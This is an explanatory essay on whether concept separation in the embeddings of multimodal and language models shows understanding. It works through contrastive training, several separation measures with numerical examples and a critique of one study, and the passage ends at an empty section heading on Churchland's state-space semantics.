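# Whether the geometric separation of concepts in multimodal models shows conceptual understanding

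## Embeddings, concepts and the inference in question

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that handles more than one medium, most often images and text. It turns each photograph or sentence into a list of numbers, and researchers can measure the distance between the lists for two concepts. If photographs of cats fall in one region and photographs of dogs in another, the model separates the two concepts geometrically. Some researchers take a clear separation as a sign that the model understands the concepts, and a blurred one as a sign that it does not. Whether they are right depends on how the model produces the numbers and on what counts as understanding a concept.

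### Embeddings in contrastive models

Researchers call such a list of numbers an embedding and treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A single number seldom means anything alone, so researchers compare whole embeddings, usually by the angle between them. The cosine of that angle is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine. In two dimensions, for example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8 and so a cosine distance of 0.2. Real embedding spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. According to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), nearly perpendicular directions in such a space can represent exponentially many concepts with little interference.

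The best-known contrastive model is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned images. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues, 2025) describes its two encoders, one for images and one for texts. The image encoder cuts a picture into patches of equal size and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). It adds one extra vector, the class token, to represent the whole picture. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, passes information among all these vectors over many layers, and a final matrix maps the class token into a space that images and texts share. The text encoder maps captions into the same space through similar steps. CLIP scales both output vectors to length one, so only their directions matter.

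In training, CLIP receives N images with their N captions at a time and computes the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of every image n with every caption m. Training drives down the following quantity, the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{nn}/\tau}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{nm}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{nn}/\tau}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{mn}/\tau}}\right)$$

The left-hand fraction is image n's score with its own caption divided by its total score over all captions. The right-hand fraction is the same ratio with images and captions swapped. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these fractions. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that τ was 0.01 at the end of CLIP's training. The only supervision is what *Generative Models* (2026) calls "pairwise identity matching". A caption counts as right only for the image it was paired with, so another image's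 caption counts as wrong even if it fits.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with a single wrong one. Dividing by 0.01 gives 30 and 25, and the right caption's share is $e^{30}/(e^{30}+e^{25})$, or 99.3%. Similarities of 0.80 and 0.75 give the same share, because only the difference matters. With a hundred wrong captions at 0.25, the share drops to about 60%, and widening the gap from 0.05 to 0.10 brings it back above 99%. Training therefore raises the right caption's similarity relative to the wrong ones, but the loss does not determine how high either should be.

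*Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) turned this into an exact condition. It considers the image-to-caption half of the loss, with a temperature that is adjusted during training, as in many real models. The loss then reaches its minimum exactly when each image has a threshold, with its own caption scoring above it by a margin and every other caption scoring below it by the same margin. The threshold can differ from image to image, and many arrangements of points satisfy the condition. In SigLIP, a Google model that scores every image-caption pair separately, all pairs must share one threshold, but that threshold can also take different values.

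Earlier theory found a much stricter optimum for a fixed temperature and an unlimited number of pairs, in which each image has the same embedding as its caption and the pairs are spread evenly over the sphere. Bangachev and colleagues object that real models work under different conditions (SigLIP2 has about ten billion training pairs in about a thousand dimensions) and keep images and captions in different regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap.

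The loss also has no term that compares one image with another. In *IsoCLIP*, Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026) showed that a training step pulls an image's embedding toward its caption's. The only image-to-image term in their calculation relates the embedding to itself and keeps its length constant. Mistretta and colleagues had already concluded that training doesn't constrain the distances between images, so two images equally far from the caption "a cat" might coincide or lie on opposite sides of it.

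Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, replied that this freedom exists only with a single caption. In a space of d dimensions, an image's similarities to d independent captions fix its position, much as distances to enough landmarks fix a place on a map, so every similarity between images can be calculated. The algebra is sound, but it starts from exact similarities between images and captions, and the loss lets those vary on either side of the threshold. Two models could both reach a loss near zero and still differ in how far they place cats from dogs. That distance follows from which captions people attach to which pictures, but the training task does not dictate its size.

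### Embeddings in generative models

Generative vision-language models produce text answers to questions about a picture. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3, three such models with openly available weights. In all three, an image encoder of the kind CLIP uses turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. A projector maps these vectors into the space where the language model represents words. The language model processes the image vectors and the words of the question together, layer by layer, and produces a probability for each possible next word.

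A researcher can read an embedding at any of these points. The image encoder's output represents the image before any language is introduced. After the projector, the same content is in the same space as the word embeddings. Each layer of the language model then produces a further embedding. Savietto and colleagues took their embeddings from the language model, reasoning that the image and the question are combined only there.

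These models represent an image as many vectors, so the researcher must also choose whether to average them or select some. An image of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 256 vectors, each with 3,584 numbers in the Qwen model and 4,096 in InternVL. Cats and dogs may be far apart at one layer and close together at another, so a claim that a generative model separates them is incomplete unless it specifies the layer and how the vectors were combined.

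### From single pictures to a concept

The embeddings described so far represent particular pictures and sentences. A photograph of a cat may also show a sofa, and its embedding reflects the sofa, the lighting and the style of photography as well as the cat. Herzog and Wang point out that in CLIP some cat pictures lie closer to a dog picture than to another cat picture. They tested search on a simple collection of cat and dog photographs, where a score of 100 means that all the right pictures came first. CLIP scored 99.3 with text queries and 87.1 with picture queries. DINOv2 and DINOv3, image encoders that learn without captions, scored 81.8 and 84.3 with picture queries, so the weakness also occurs without caption training. Herzog and Wang attribute it to ambiguity, because a picture query does not show which of its contents the searcher cares about.

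To study the concept "cat", researchers need a single point or direction that represents it, called a concept embedding. The simplest way to get one is to embed the name with a text encoder, in a phrase such as "a photo of a cat", which requires no pictures. However, the result lies on the text side of the modality gap, and the embeddings of two names may be related differently from the embeddings of the pictures they describe.

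Averaging images avoids the detour through words. The researcher embeds many cat pictures and takes their mean, the centroid, in which the sofas and the lighting largely cancel out. Savietto and colleagues go one step further and subtract the mean $\mu_{glob}$ of all embeddings from the mean $\mu_{cat}$ of the cat embeddings:

$$v_{cat} = \frac{\mu_{cat} - \mu_{glob}}{\lVert \mu_{cat} - \mu_{glob} \rVert}$$

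This removes what all pictures have in common and leaves the direction in which cat pictures differ from the average. That direction also reflects whatever else the cat pictures share, so if every cat in the collection is indoors, part of it stands for "indoors".

A third kind of concept embedding comes from contrasting inputs that contain the concept with inputs that do not. The simplest version is the mean embedding of scenes with a cat minus the mean embedding of otherwise similar scenes without one. Alternatively, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an embedding whether the concept is present, and use the direction it learns. Savietto and colleagues did this for colours and shapes, and they warn that a probe may learn a shortcut, a feature that happens to sort the training pictures without capturing the concept. They also inserted both kinds of direction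 into the models to see whether the answers changed accordingly, a test known as steering. The directions computed from means (centroids) worked more reliably than those from probes.

All of these methods start from a concept that the researcher has picked. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) instead derived the directions from the data. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large set, on 600,000 embeddings from each of four models. Almost every direction became active for images only or for texts only, so a "cat" direction found this way is likely to represent either cat pictures or cat words. Many of these directions were nevertheless almost perpendicular to the difference between the two media, and so carried meaning that both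 could share. The method is also less dependable for rare concepts. With a set of 4,096 directions, the 512 most active ones were much the same in repeated runs (average similarity 0.92), but the average for the whole set was only 0.16.

### What understanding a concept can mean

"The model understands what a cat is" can refer to at least three different abilities. The most modest is discrimination, which means telling instances of the concept from everything else. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) write this as an inequality in *Is CLIP ideal?*, requiring the embedding of a cat picture to be more similar to the embedding of "cat" than to that of any other object's name.

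Recognition is more demanding because the model has to treat a thing as the same across different appearances and media, such as a sleeping cat, a standing cat, a pencil sketch of a cat and the word "cat". A model can do this for some variations and not for others. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, found that two image classifiers responded almost identically to sleeping and standing cats, while pictures of Turkish roads produced responses clearly different from the typical pattern for Indian roads.

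The most demanding ability is using concepts correctly in new combinations and inferences. Someone who understands "yellow" and "coat" knows what "not a yellow coat" rules out. Similarly, someone who understands "red" and "cube" knows which object is red in a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere, which researchers call binding. CLIP is good at finding yellow coats, but Kang and colleagues report that search engines built on it also return pictures of yellow coats for the query "not a yellow coat". A model can therefore discriminate a concept well and still fail to use it correctly. Whether a model has any conscious experience of cats or coats is a separate question from all three abilities.

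### The two inferences and three views of them

Inferring that a model understands concepts because it separates them assumes that separation is sufficient for understanding. Inferring a lack of understanding from a lack of separation requires a different assumption, that separation is necessary. A person can consistently accept either assumption and reject the other.

Ponde and colleagues found both separation and a near absence of it, though in image classifiers and language models rather than multimodal ones. With 100 pictures each of cats, dogs and cars, both of their classifiers kept the three groups apart and placed cats closer to dogs than to cars. They took this as evidence that the classifiers not only label concepts but also organise them in relation to one another. For text, they divided the average distance between two groups of sentences by the average distance within each group,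 so a ratio of 1 means no separation. The ratio for sentences about computer science and lines from Shakespeare was 1.41 in one language model and 1.49 in the other. For hateful and other tweets about the 2020 US election, it was 1.01 in both. Ponde and colleagues write that missing separation "does not imply that classification is impossible" and is a reason to investigate further; they stop short of concluding that the models have no grasp of hate speech.

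The strength of either inference depends on the ability in question. If two groups of pictures lie well apart, a simple rule can sort them, so separation is good evidence that a model can discriminate between them. It is much weaker evidence that the model can use the concepts correctly, as the yellow coats suggest. In the other direction, a lack of separation doesn't rule out discrimination, because a model might tell two concepts apart by a difference too slight to show in an average distance. Peirone (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, also calls it unclear whether the embeddings of vision-language models match the way a person would naturally describe the same picture.

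On one view, having a concept is just having the right geometry, so a model that places cats near dogs and far from cars has grasped something of what cats are. Opponents hold that geometry alone cannot show understanding, because points can have all the right relations to one another without being about cats. On a third view, separation counts as evidence of understanding only if the model uses it, which researchers can test by altering an embedding and checking whether the model's answers change to match.

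## How the separation of two concepts is measured

Researchers measure the separation of two concepts in several ways, and the choice of measure can change whether the same embeddings count as separated. Some measures compare only the centroids, others compare the gap between the concepts with the spread within each, and one depends on the closest pair of examples.

### Distance between centroids

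The simplest measure reduces each concept to its centroid and takes the cosine distance between the two. For concepts A and B with centroids $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, it is

$$D_{cent} = 1 - \frac{\mu_A \cdot \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_A \rVert \, \lVert \mu_B \rVert}$$

The cosine between two centroids doesn't measure how widely the examples are spread around them, so the centroids can lie far apart while the examples overlap heavily. It also doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) gives an example in which multiplying the vector (0.8, 0.6) by five changes its length from 1 to 5 but not its cosine with (1, 0). Leaving out length does no harm if only the pattern of features matters, but it discards information if length reflects something like confidence.

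A more serious objection is that cosines depend on the scale of individual coordinates, which can be arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) showed this for matrix factorisation, in which a model predicts a score by multiplying two embeddings, one for each of the things it compares. Stretching a coordinate in every embedding on one side and shrinking it by the same factor on the other leaves every prediction unchanged, but it can change the cosine between two embeddings on the same side. For example, the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine distance of 1. Tripling the first coordinate of each gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine distance of 0.2.

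*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the point to every invertible linear change of coordinates. Such a change preserves the information in the embeddings but alters their cosines, so the paper recommends using quantities that the change does not affect. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the arbitrariness comes from training that does not constrain angles, and that it disappears when embeddings must have length one. This reply applies to the output of CLIP, which has that constraint, but not automatically to the internal layers of a generative model, where vectors can have any length.

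When the concept embedding is the embedding of a name, word frequency also affects the cosine. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that cosine underestimates the similarity of frequent words compared with human ratings. In one of its regressions, doubling a word's frequency lowered the cosine by 0.011. The effect is small, but it can increase the measured separation between two common names for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

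### Separation ratio and silhouette

The separation ratio divides the average distance between the concepts by the average distance within them. With n examples $a_i$ of concept A, n examples $b_j$ of concept B and a distance d, usually cosine distance, it is

$$R = \frac{D_{AB}}{\tfrac{1}{2}(D_A + D_B)}, \qquad D_{AB} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} d(a_i, b_j), \qquad D_A = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} d(a_i, a_j)$$

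Suppose concept A has three examples, unit vectors in a plane at 10, 20 and 30 degrees, and concept B has three at 50, 60 and 70 degrees. Vectors of the same concept are 10 or 20 degrees apart, and their average cosine distance is 0.030. Vectors of different concepts are 20 to 60 degrees apart, and their average cosine distance is 0.249. The ratio of the between-concept average to the within-concept average is 8.25. The centroids point at 20 and 60 degrees, so the cosine distance between them is 0.234.

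If every vector also had a third coordinate of 3, representing a strong feature shared by all the pictures, the squared length of each vector would rise from 1 to 10, and the cosine of a pair at angle θ would become (cos θ + 9)/10. Every cosine distance between examples would shrink to a tenth of its value, averaging 0.003 within the concepts and 0.025 between them, but the ratio would stay at 8.25. A raw cosine distance of 0.025 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two examples of the same concept are.

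Subtracting the mean of all embeddings removes a shared component of this kind. But if there are only two concepts, with the same number of examples each, their centroids then point in exactly opposite directions, and the cosine distance between them is 2 whatever the data. When spreads and gaps are measured over many classes, the subtraction can change the result very little. For an image classifier with a cosine-based loss, *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) reports a class separation index of 0.6406 using plain cosine distance, 0.6389 after subtracting the mean and 0.6406 using Euclidean (straight-line) distance.

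Ratios from different papers are comparable only if they use the same averaging method. *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* (2022) includes the zero distance from each example to itself in the within-class average, and includes pairs from the same class in the between-class average. For the six vectors, these conventions give averages of 0.020 and 0.135 and a ratio of 6.69 instead of 8.25. The first convention alone would raise the ratio from 8.25 to 12.4. With 100 examples per concept, self-distances lower the within-concept average by 1%, which is negligible unless the ratio is close to 1.

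The silhouette makes a similar comparison for each example separately. If a(i) is the average distance from example i to the others of its own concept and b(i) its average distance to the other concept, then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i), b(i)\}}$$

The score is near 1 for an example well inside its own group, near 0 for one on the border and negative for one closer to the other group. In the plane example, the vectors at 30 and 50 degrees, which are the closest to the opposite group, each score 0.74, and those at 20 and 60 degrees each score 0.94. The average over all six is 0.86. Individual scores identify the examples near the border, but researchers usually report only the average, which can be high even when a minority of examples are closer to the other group.

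*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses the silhouette alongside two other indices, d′ and the contrastive ratio. The paper groups vision models into families, but the formulas also apply to pictures grouped by concept. d′ is the average similarity within groups minus the average similarity between groups, divided by the typical standard deviation of the two. The contrastive ratio is the same difference divided by the sum of the two averages. Two of the methods tested had similar d′ values, 3.95 and 3.59, but their silhouettes were 0.56 and 0.30, so one grouping would seem far clearer than the other if judged by the silhouette alone.

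For the six vectors, d′ is about 2.4 with or without the third coordinate. Adding that coordinate lowers the contrastive ratio from 0.127 to 0.011, because the shared component raises all the similarities in the ratio's denominator. A ratio index can therefore have the same problem as raw distances.

### Mahalanobis distance and maximum mean discrepancy

The measures so far treat every direction in the space alike. Mahalanobis distance instead expresses the gap between the centroids in units of the examples' own spread along each direction:

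$$D_M = \sqrt{(\mu_A - \mu_B)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_A - \mu_B)}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much the examples vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. A gap of 6 counts as 6 in a direction where examples typically deviate from their centroid by 1, but as only 0.5 where they typically deviate by 12.

Researchers also measure the distance from a single example to a concept. *A Two-Stage Approach to Few-Shot Learning for Image Recognition* (2019) points out that comparing Euclidean distances to several centroids assumes that all classes have the same spread. Suppose a new picture lies 4 units from the centroid of a concept with a spread of 2, and 3 units from the centroid of a concept with a spread of 1. The picture is closer to the second concept by Euclidean distance. Mahalanobis distance accounts for spread, in this example by dividing each distance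 by the concept's spread. The results are 2 and 3, so the picture fits the first concept better.

Stretching a coordinate changes the gap and the spread by the same factor, so the Mahalanobis distance does not change. It also stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, which meets the requirement in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. However, estimating it takes a lot of data. In 2,880 dimensions, Σ has more than four million distinct entries, and a covariance matrix computed from a few hundred examples has no inverse. Researchers have to reduce the number of dimensions or adjust the matrix first, and the distance they get depends on how they do it.

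Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the two distributions as wholes. The researcher chooses a function k(x, y) for the similarity of two embeddings, often $\exp(-\lVert x - y \rVert^2 / 2h^2)$, which falls from 1 toward 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within A, plus the average within B, minus twice the average between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a, a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b, b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a, b)$$

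If the two concepts have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero, apart from chance variation. MMD can also detect differences that the centroids do not show. Suppose half of A's examples lie at −1 on a line and half at +1, while half of B's lie at −3 and half at +3. Both centroids are at 0, so every measure based on the distance between them is zero, but the squared MMD with h = 1 is 0.93.

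MMD does not show why two sets of embeddings differ. If all the cat pictures come from one camera and all the dog pictures from another, differences between the cameras contribute to the MMD as well as differences between the animals. MMD also depends on h. When h is very large, all embeddings count as alike and MMD shrinks toward zero, however clearly the concepts differ.

### Nearest-centroid accuracy and the hidden boundary

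A different approach is to test whether the geometry is good enough for sorting new examples. The researcher computes the centroids $\hat{\mu}_A$ and $\hat{\mu}_B$ from one set of labelled examples and assigns each new embedding x to A if

$$\lVert x - \hat{\mu}_A \rVert^2 < \lVert x - \hat{\mu}_B \rVert^2$$

and to B otherwise. The share of correct assignments is the held-out nearest-centroid accuracy. The new examples must play no part in computing the centroids, since in a space with more dimensions than examples a linear rule can usually fit even random labels. In the plane example, each of the six vectors, held out in turn, goes to the right concept.

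Accuracy can be 100% whether two concepts are barely separated or far apart. The rule also fails for the examples at ±1 and ±3, whose centroids coincide, although a different rule, "more than 2 from zero", would sort them perfectly. Within these limits, accuracy shows whether a usable boundary exists, which the separation ratio does not.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose two concepts in 2,880 dimensions are each a bell-shaped cloud with variance 1 in every dimension, and their centroids are 6 apart. The average squared distance between two examples of the same concept is 2 × 2,880 = 5,760. By an identity given in *Geometric Mean Improves Loss For Few-Shot Learning* (2025), the mean squared distance from a point to the members of a class equals its squared distance to their centroid plus the variance within the class. The average squared distance between examples of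 different concepts is therefore 5,760 + 6² = 5,796, which is only 1.006 times the average within a concept. Cosine ratios can shrink toward 1 in the same way, because for vectors of length one the cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance.

Along the line through the two centroids, however, the other 2,879 dimensions do not matter. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 on that line and its centre is 3 from the midpoint. For clouds of this shape, *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022) gives the error of the best rule as

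$$P_e = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where r is the distance between the centroids, σ the standard deviation and Φ(z) the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. With r = 6 and σ = 1, the error is 1 − Φ(3), or about 0.13%. A ratio that looks like no separation at all is compatible with a classifier that errs roughly once in 740 cases.

*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) uses two quantities to measure this contrast. The first is the total variance of both classes over all directions, divided by the squared distance between the centroids, which in the example is 5,760/36 = 160. The second, the directional version, is a class's variance along the line between the centroids, divided by the same squared distance, which is 1/36, or 0.028. For known centroids, the paper's theory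 guarantees that the error is at most four times the directional figure, here 11%, whatever the shape of the clouds, and the error is much lower than that for bell-shaped clouds.

Luthra and colleagues report that when models train without class labels, the variance along the directions that separate classes falls sharply, while the total variance within classes stays large. They found this for several kinds of training, including multimodal training. Measures that average over all directions can therefore understate how well a simple classifier could separate the classes.

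The 0.13% error rate assumes that the classifier knows the right direction. If it has to estimate the centroids from 100 examples of each concept, random errors in 2,880 dimensions tilt the boundary, and about 3% of new examples fall on the wrong side. With 10 examples of each, nearly a quarter do. The same random errors inflate the measured distance between the centroids. *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* also warns about this bias. With 100 examples per concept, the centroids in this example would appear to be about 9.7 apart instead of 6, and the centroids of two samples of the same concept would appear to be 7.6 apart.

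A permutation test shows how large a difference chance alone could produce. The researcher pools the examples, shuffles the concept labels many times and recomputes the measure after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the observed one. With 100 examples of each concept in 2,880 dimensions, shuffling would move the ratio by only about 0.0003 in either direction, so an observed excess of 0.006 would be far outside that range. The test can show that a small excess is unlikely to be due to chance, but not whether the concept or some other difference between the two samples caused it.

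### Local Concept Embeddings and the closest pair

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, used a measure that looks at the extremes instead of the averages. They first compute a separate concept embedding from each picture. Given a photograph in which people have outlined the cat, they look for weights that combine the feature maps of one layer into a single map matching the outline. The list of weights is the local concept embedding for that picture. The pairwise separation of two concepts is then

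$$\mathrm{Sep}(A, B) = \frac{\min_{a \in A,\, b \in B} \lVert a - b \rVert}{\max_{x, y \in A \cup B} \lVert x - y \rVert}$$

Pairwise separation divides the distance between the two closest examples from different concepts by the largest distance between any two examples in the combined set, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Absolute separation divides the smallest distance from concept A to any other concept by the average distance within A. For the six vectors in the plane, pairwise separation is 0.35 and absolute separation is 1.50.

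Because the numerator depends on a single pair, one wrong label can greatly change pairwise separation. If a copy of the vector at 30 degrees is added to the example and wrongly labeled B, the separation ratio falls from 8.25 to 3.31, which still suggests two groups, but pairwise separation falls to 0. Mikriukov and colleagues found such errors in their own material, where some identical regions of a picture had two labels, such as "car" and "truck". Even with perfect labels, pairwise separation tends to fall as researchers add pictures, because a larger sample can only reduce the distance between the closest pair and increase the distance between the farthest pair.

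One study examined six vision models without any text component, using 3,212 outlined instances of 19 categories from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 165 pictures of capybaras, an animal the models had not seen in training. In all six, separation was low among cars, trucks and buses, between buses and trains, and between cats and dogs. In some models, it was also low between boats and elephants, which both appeared near water, and between people and horses, which often appeared together. The local embeddings partly reflect the background, because they capture what sets an object apart from its surroundings in that picture. A low value can result from related meanings, shared settings, labelling errors or a category as broad as "truck", which covered vans, pickups and semi-trailers.

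Two further measures in the study depend less on a single pair. The overlap ratio is the share of A's examples whose nearest neighbour in B is closer than their nearest neighbour in A. It can change when A and B are swapped. Cars intruded especially into the region of trucks, and Mikriukov and colleagues think this is probably because cars were the most numerous category after people. Purity is the share of examples that belong to the most common concept in their cluster. To form the clusters, the study first merges similar embeddings step by step, ignoring their labels. It then works back down from the whole set, dividing each group until more than 80% of its examples have the same label or it holds less than 5% of all examples. On COCO, the purity of DETR, an object detector, fell from 0.48 in an early encoder layer to 0.22 in the last one. In the image classifier SWIN, it rose from 0.46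 to 0.61 between the two layers tested. None of these measures tests for convexity, the property that whatever lies between two examples of a concept also belongs to it.

### The study by Ponde and colleagues

Ponde and colleagues applied several of these measures to image classifiers and language models. For images, they used the layer just before the final classification in ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, both trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Cats, dogs and cars stayed separate under Euclidean, cosine and Mahalanobis distance.

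They also built what they call an activation blueprint for each concept, by averaging the embeddings of 100 pictures and scaling the result so that its entries sum to one. They scaled each test picture in the same way and compared its pattern P with the blueprint Q:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P(k) \log \frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two patterns is 0 when they are identical and grows as they become more different. For cats, dogs and cars, it was lowest between a picture and the blueprint of its own concept.

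Pictures of two concepts without an ImageNet label, rangoli (a South Asian art form with geometric and floral patterns) and microscopy, deviated much more from their own blueprints than pictures of concepts with a label. The classifiers also scattered them over unrelated labels. The most common label covered 22% of the rangoli pictures in ResNet-50 and 14% in MobileNetV2. For microscopy, it covered 15% and 12%. The classifiers gave a label of the right kind to over 75% of the cat pictures and around 90% of the dog and car pictures.

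The comparison of labels somewhat overstates the difference, because Ponde and colleagues merged the labels for cat breeds, dog breeds and car types into one group each, but no such family of labels existed for rangoli. The high divergence shows that rangoli pictures have no common activation pattern in these networks, but not that they overlap with other pictures, since a widely scattered concept can still have a clear boundary. Some compactness is also expected for the familiar concepts, because training with labels tends to draw the examples of each class toward a single point, an effect Luthra and colleagues call neural collapse.

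For text, Ponde and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, a generative language model with 2,880 dimensions, and BERT-large, an older model with 1,024 dimensions that learned by filling in missing words. They averaged each sentence's final-layer vectors to get its embedding. They took 100 sentences for each of six groups and compared the groups in three pairs, which they chose to be progressively harder for people to tell apart: computer science versus Shakespeare, information security versus theory of computation, and hateful versus other tweets.

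Besides the cosine ratio, they tested whether the groups differ in the shape of their spread. They reduced the embeddings to 50 dimensions, computed a covariance matrix for each group and measured the difference as

$$\tilde{F} = \frac{\lVert \Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 \rVert_F}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \Sigma_1 \rVert_F + \lVert \Sigma_2 \rVert_F\right)}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Equal covariances give 0. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles supplied the p-values. Each cell of the table gives GPT-OSS first and BERT second.

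| Pair | Cosine ratio | Covariance difference | p-value of the covariance difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science / Shakespeare | 1.406 / 1.487 | 1.238 / 1.267 | < 0.001 / < 0.001 |
| Information security / theory of computation | 1.358 / 1.505 | 1.268 / 1.195 | < 0.001 / < 0.001 |
| Hateful / other tweets | 1.012 / 1.012 | 0.416 / 0.492 | 0.025 / 0.130 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation weakens as a distinction becomes less clear to people. The drop from the academic texts to the tweets fits this conclusion, but the results for the two academic pairs do not consistently fit it. The cosine ratio is higher for the first pair in GPT-OSS, as the conclusion predicts, but in BERT it is higher for the second pair (1.505) than for the first (1.487). The covariance difference is higher for the first pair in BERT but higher for the second in GPT-OSS.

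The pairs also differ in how much style and topic distinguish their two groups. The computer science sentences are textbook definitions, such as "An algorithm is a finite sequence of well-defined instructions", while the Shakespeare group consists of famous lines from plays. A model could separate them by style or century without understanding computer science. The two academic fields share a style but use different technical vocabulary. Ponde and colleagues deliberately took all the tweets from one collection so that differences in platform or topic would not be mistaken for differences in hatefulness, and the same names and hashtags occur in both groups. This makes the tweets a fairer test of the concept, but the fall from about 1.4 to 1.01 may reflect the loss of topic and style cues as much as the ambiguity of hate speech.

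It is also unclear how much separation a ratio of 1.012 represents. They define the ratio only briefly and do not specify whether the within-group average includes self-distances. If it does, two groups of 100 sentences with no difference between them would have a ratio of about 1.010, so self-distances would account for almost all of the reported ratio's excess over 1. If it does not, the 2,880-dimension example shows that a ratio this small is compatible with a very accurate boundary, although real embeddings are far less evenly spread than that example assumes. A permutation test on the ratio would have helped, but they ran one only on the covariances. Held-out accuracy would have been even more informative, especially since they accept that classification may be possible without separation.

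They also split an overall measure of the difference between the two groups of tweets into a part due to the centroids and a part due to the covariances. The covariances accounted for 93 to 94%, which they offer as further evidence that the centroids barely differ. That figure is hard to interpret, because covariances estimated from 100 sentences in 50 dimensions differ noticeably even between two samples of the same kind of text. The share could be just as high if the groups did not differ at all.

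Finally, Ponde and colleagues tested whether the models would separate the tweets when told the task. They put the instruction "Classify this text as hate speech or not hate speech:" before every tweet and averaged only the tweet's vectors. The covariance difference fell slightly, from 0.416 to 0.389 in GPT-OSS (p = 0.058) and from 0.492 to 0.483 in BERT (p = 0.165). For computer science and Shakespeare in GPT-OSS, it fell from 1.238 to 1.157 and stayed far above chance. They attribute the decline to the identical instruction, which pulls all the embeddings toward a common region.

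This is weaker evidence that the models don't understand hate speech than it might seem. BERT did not learn to follow instructions. GPT-OSS produces its answer after the last word of the input, so averaging over all the words of a tweet could dilute what the model has computed by then. The study did not compare the embeddings with the models' own answers, and it tried only one wording for each pair. Ponde and colleagues call their findings indicative rather than conclusive, and note that they looked only at the final layer of the language models and at a single collection of tweets. None of their four networks was multimodal, so how far the results apply to a model like CLIP is untested.

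## The view that having a concept is having the right geometry

If a concept is just a position in a structured space, measuring distances between embeddings is a direct way to find out which concepts a model has. The philosopher Paul Churchland defended a view of this kind in the late 1980s. His critics Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore called it state-space semantics.

### Churchland's state-space semantics

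Churchland treated a network's pattern of activity as a point in a space, much as researchers now treat embeddings. He held that the distance between two points reflects how similar the patterns are in meaning. On this view, a pattern means "dog" because it lies near the pattern for "wolf", further from the one for "horse" and very far from the one for "lightbulb".

*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) lists several findings from psychology that favour this view. People largely agree about which things are similar, they recognise a word faster when a related word comes just before it, and they treat some members of a category as more typical than others. Distances in a space of concepts would explain all three findings. *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Roger Shepard, who arranged items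 as points so that the distances matched people's judgements of similarity. His method recovered the colour wheel from ratings of pairs of colours.

On this view, the separation of two concepts is only a small part of the evidence, because 20 concepts have 190 distances between them and the distance between cats and dogs is just one. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, drew ten hypothetical arrangements of items from two categories and noted that the categories can be told apart in eight of them. In one arrangement, the items form two clusters. In another, they lie along two parallel lines, with each item opposite a partner from the other category. In a third, one category collapses to a point while the other keeps its internal differences. A model could separate cats from dogs in any of these ways, but Churchland's view would credit it with the concept "cat" only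 if cats were also roughly the right distances from kittens, tigers and cars.

### The objection from different dimensions

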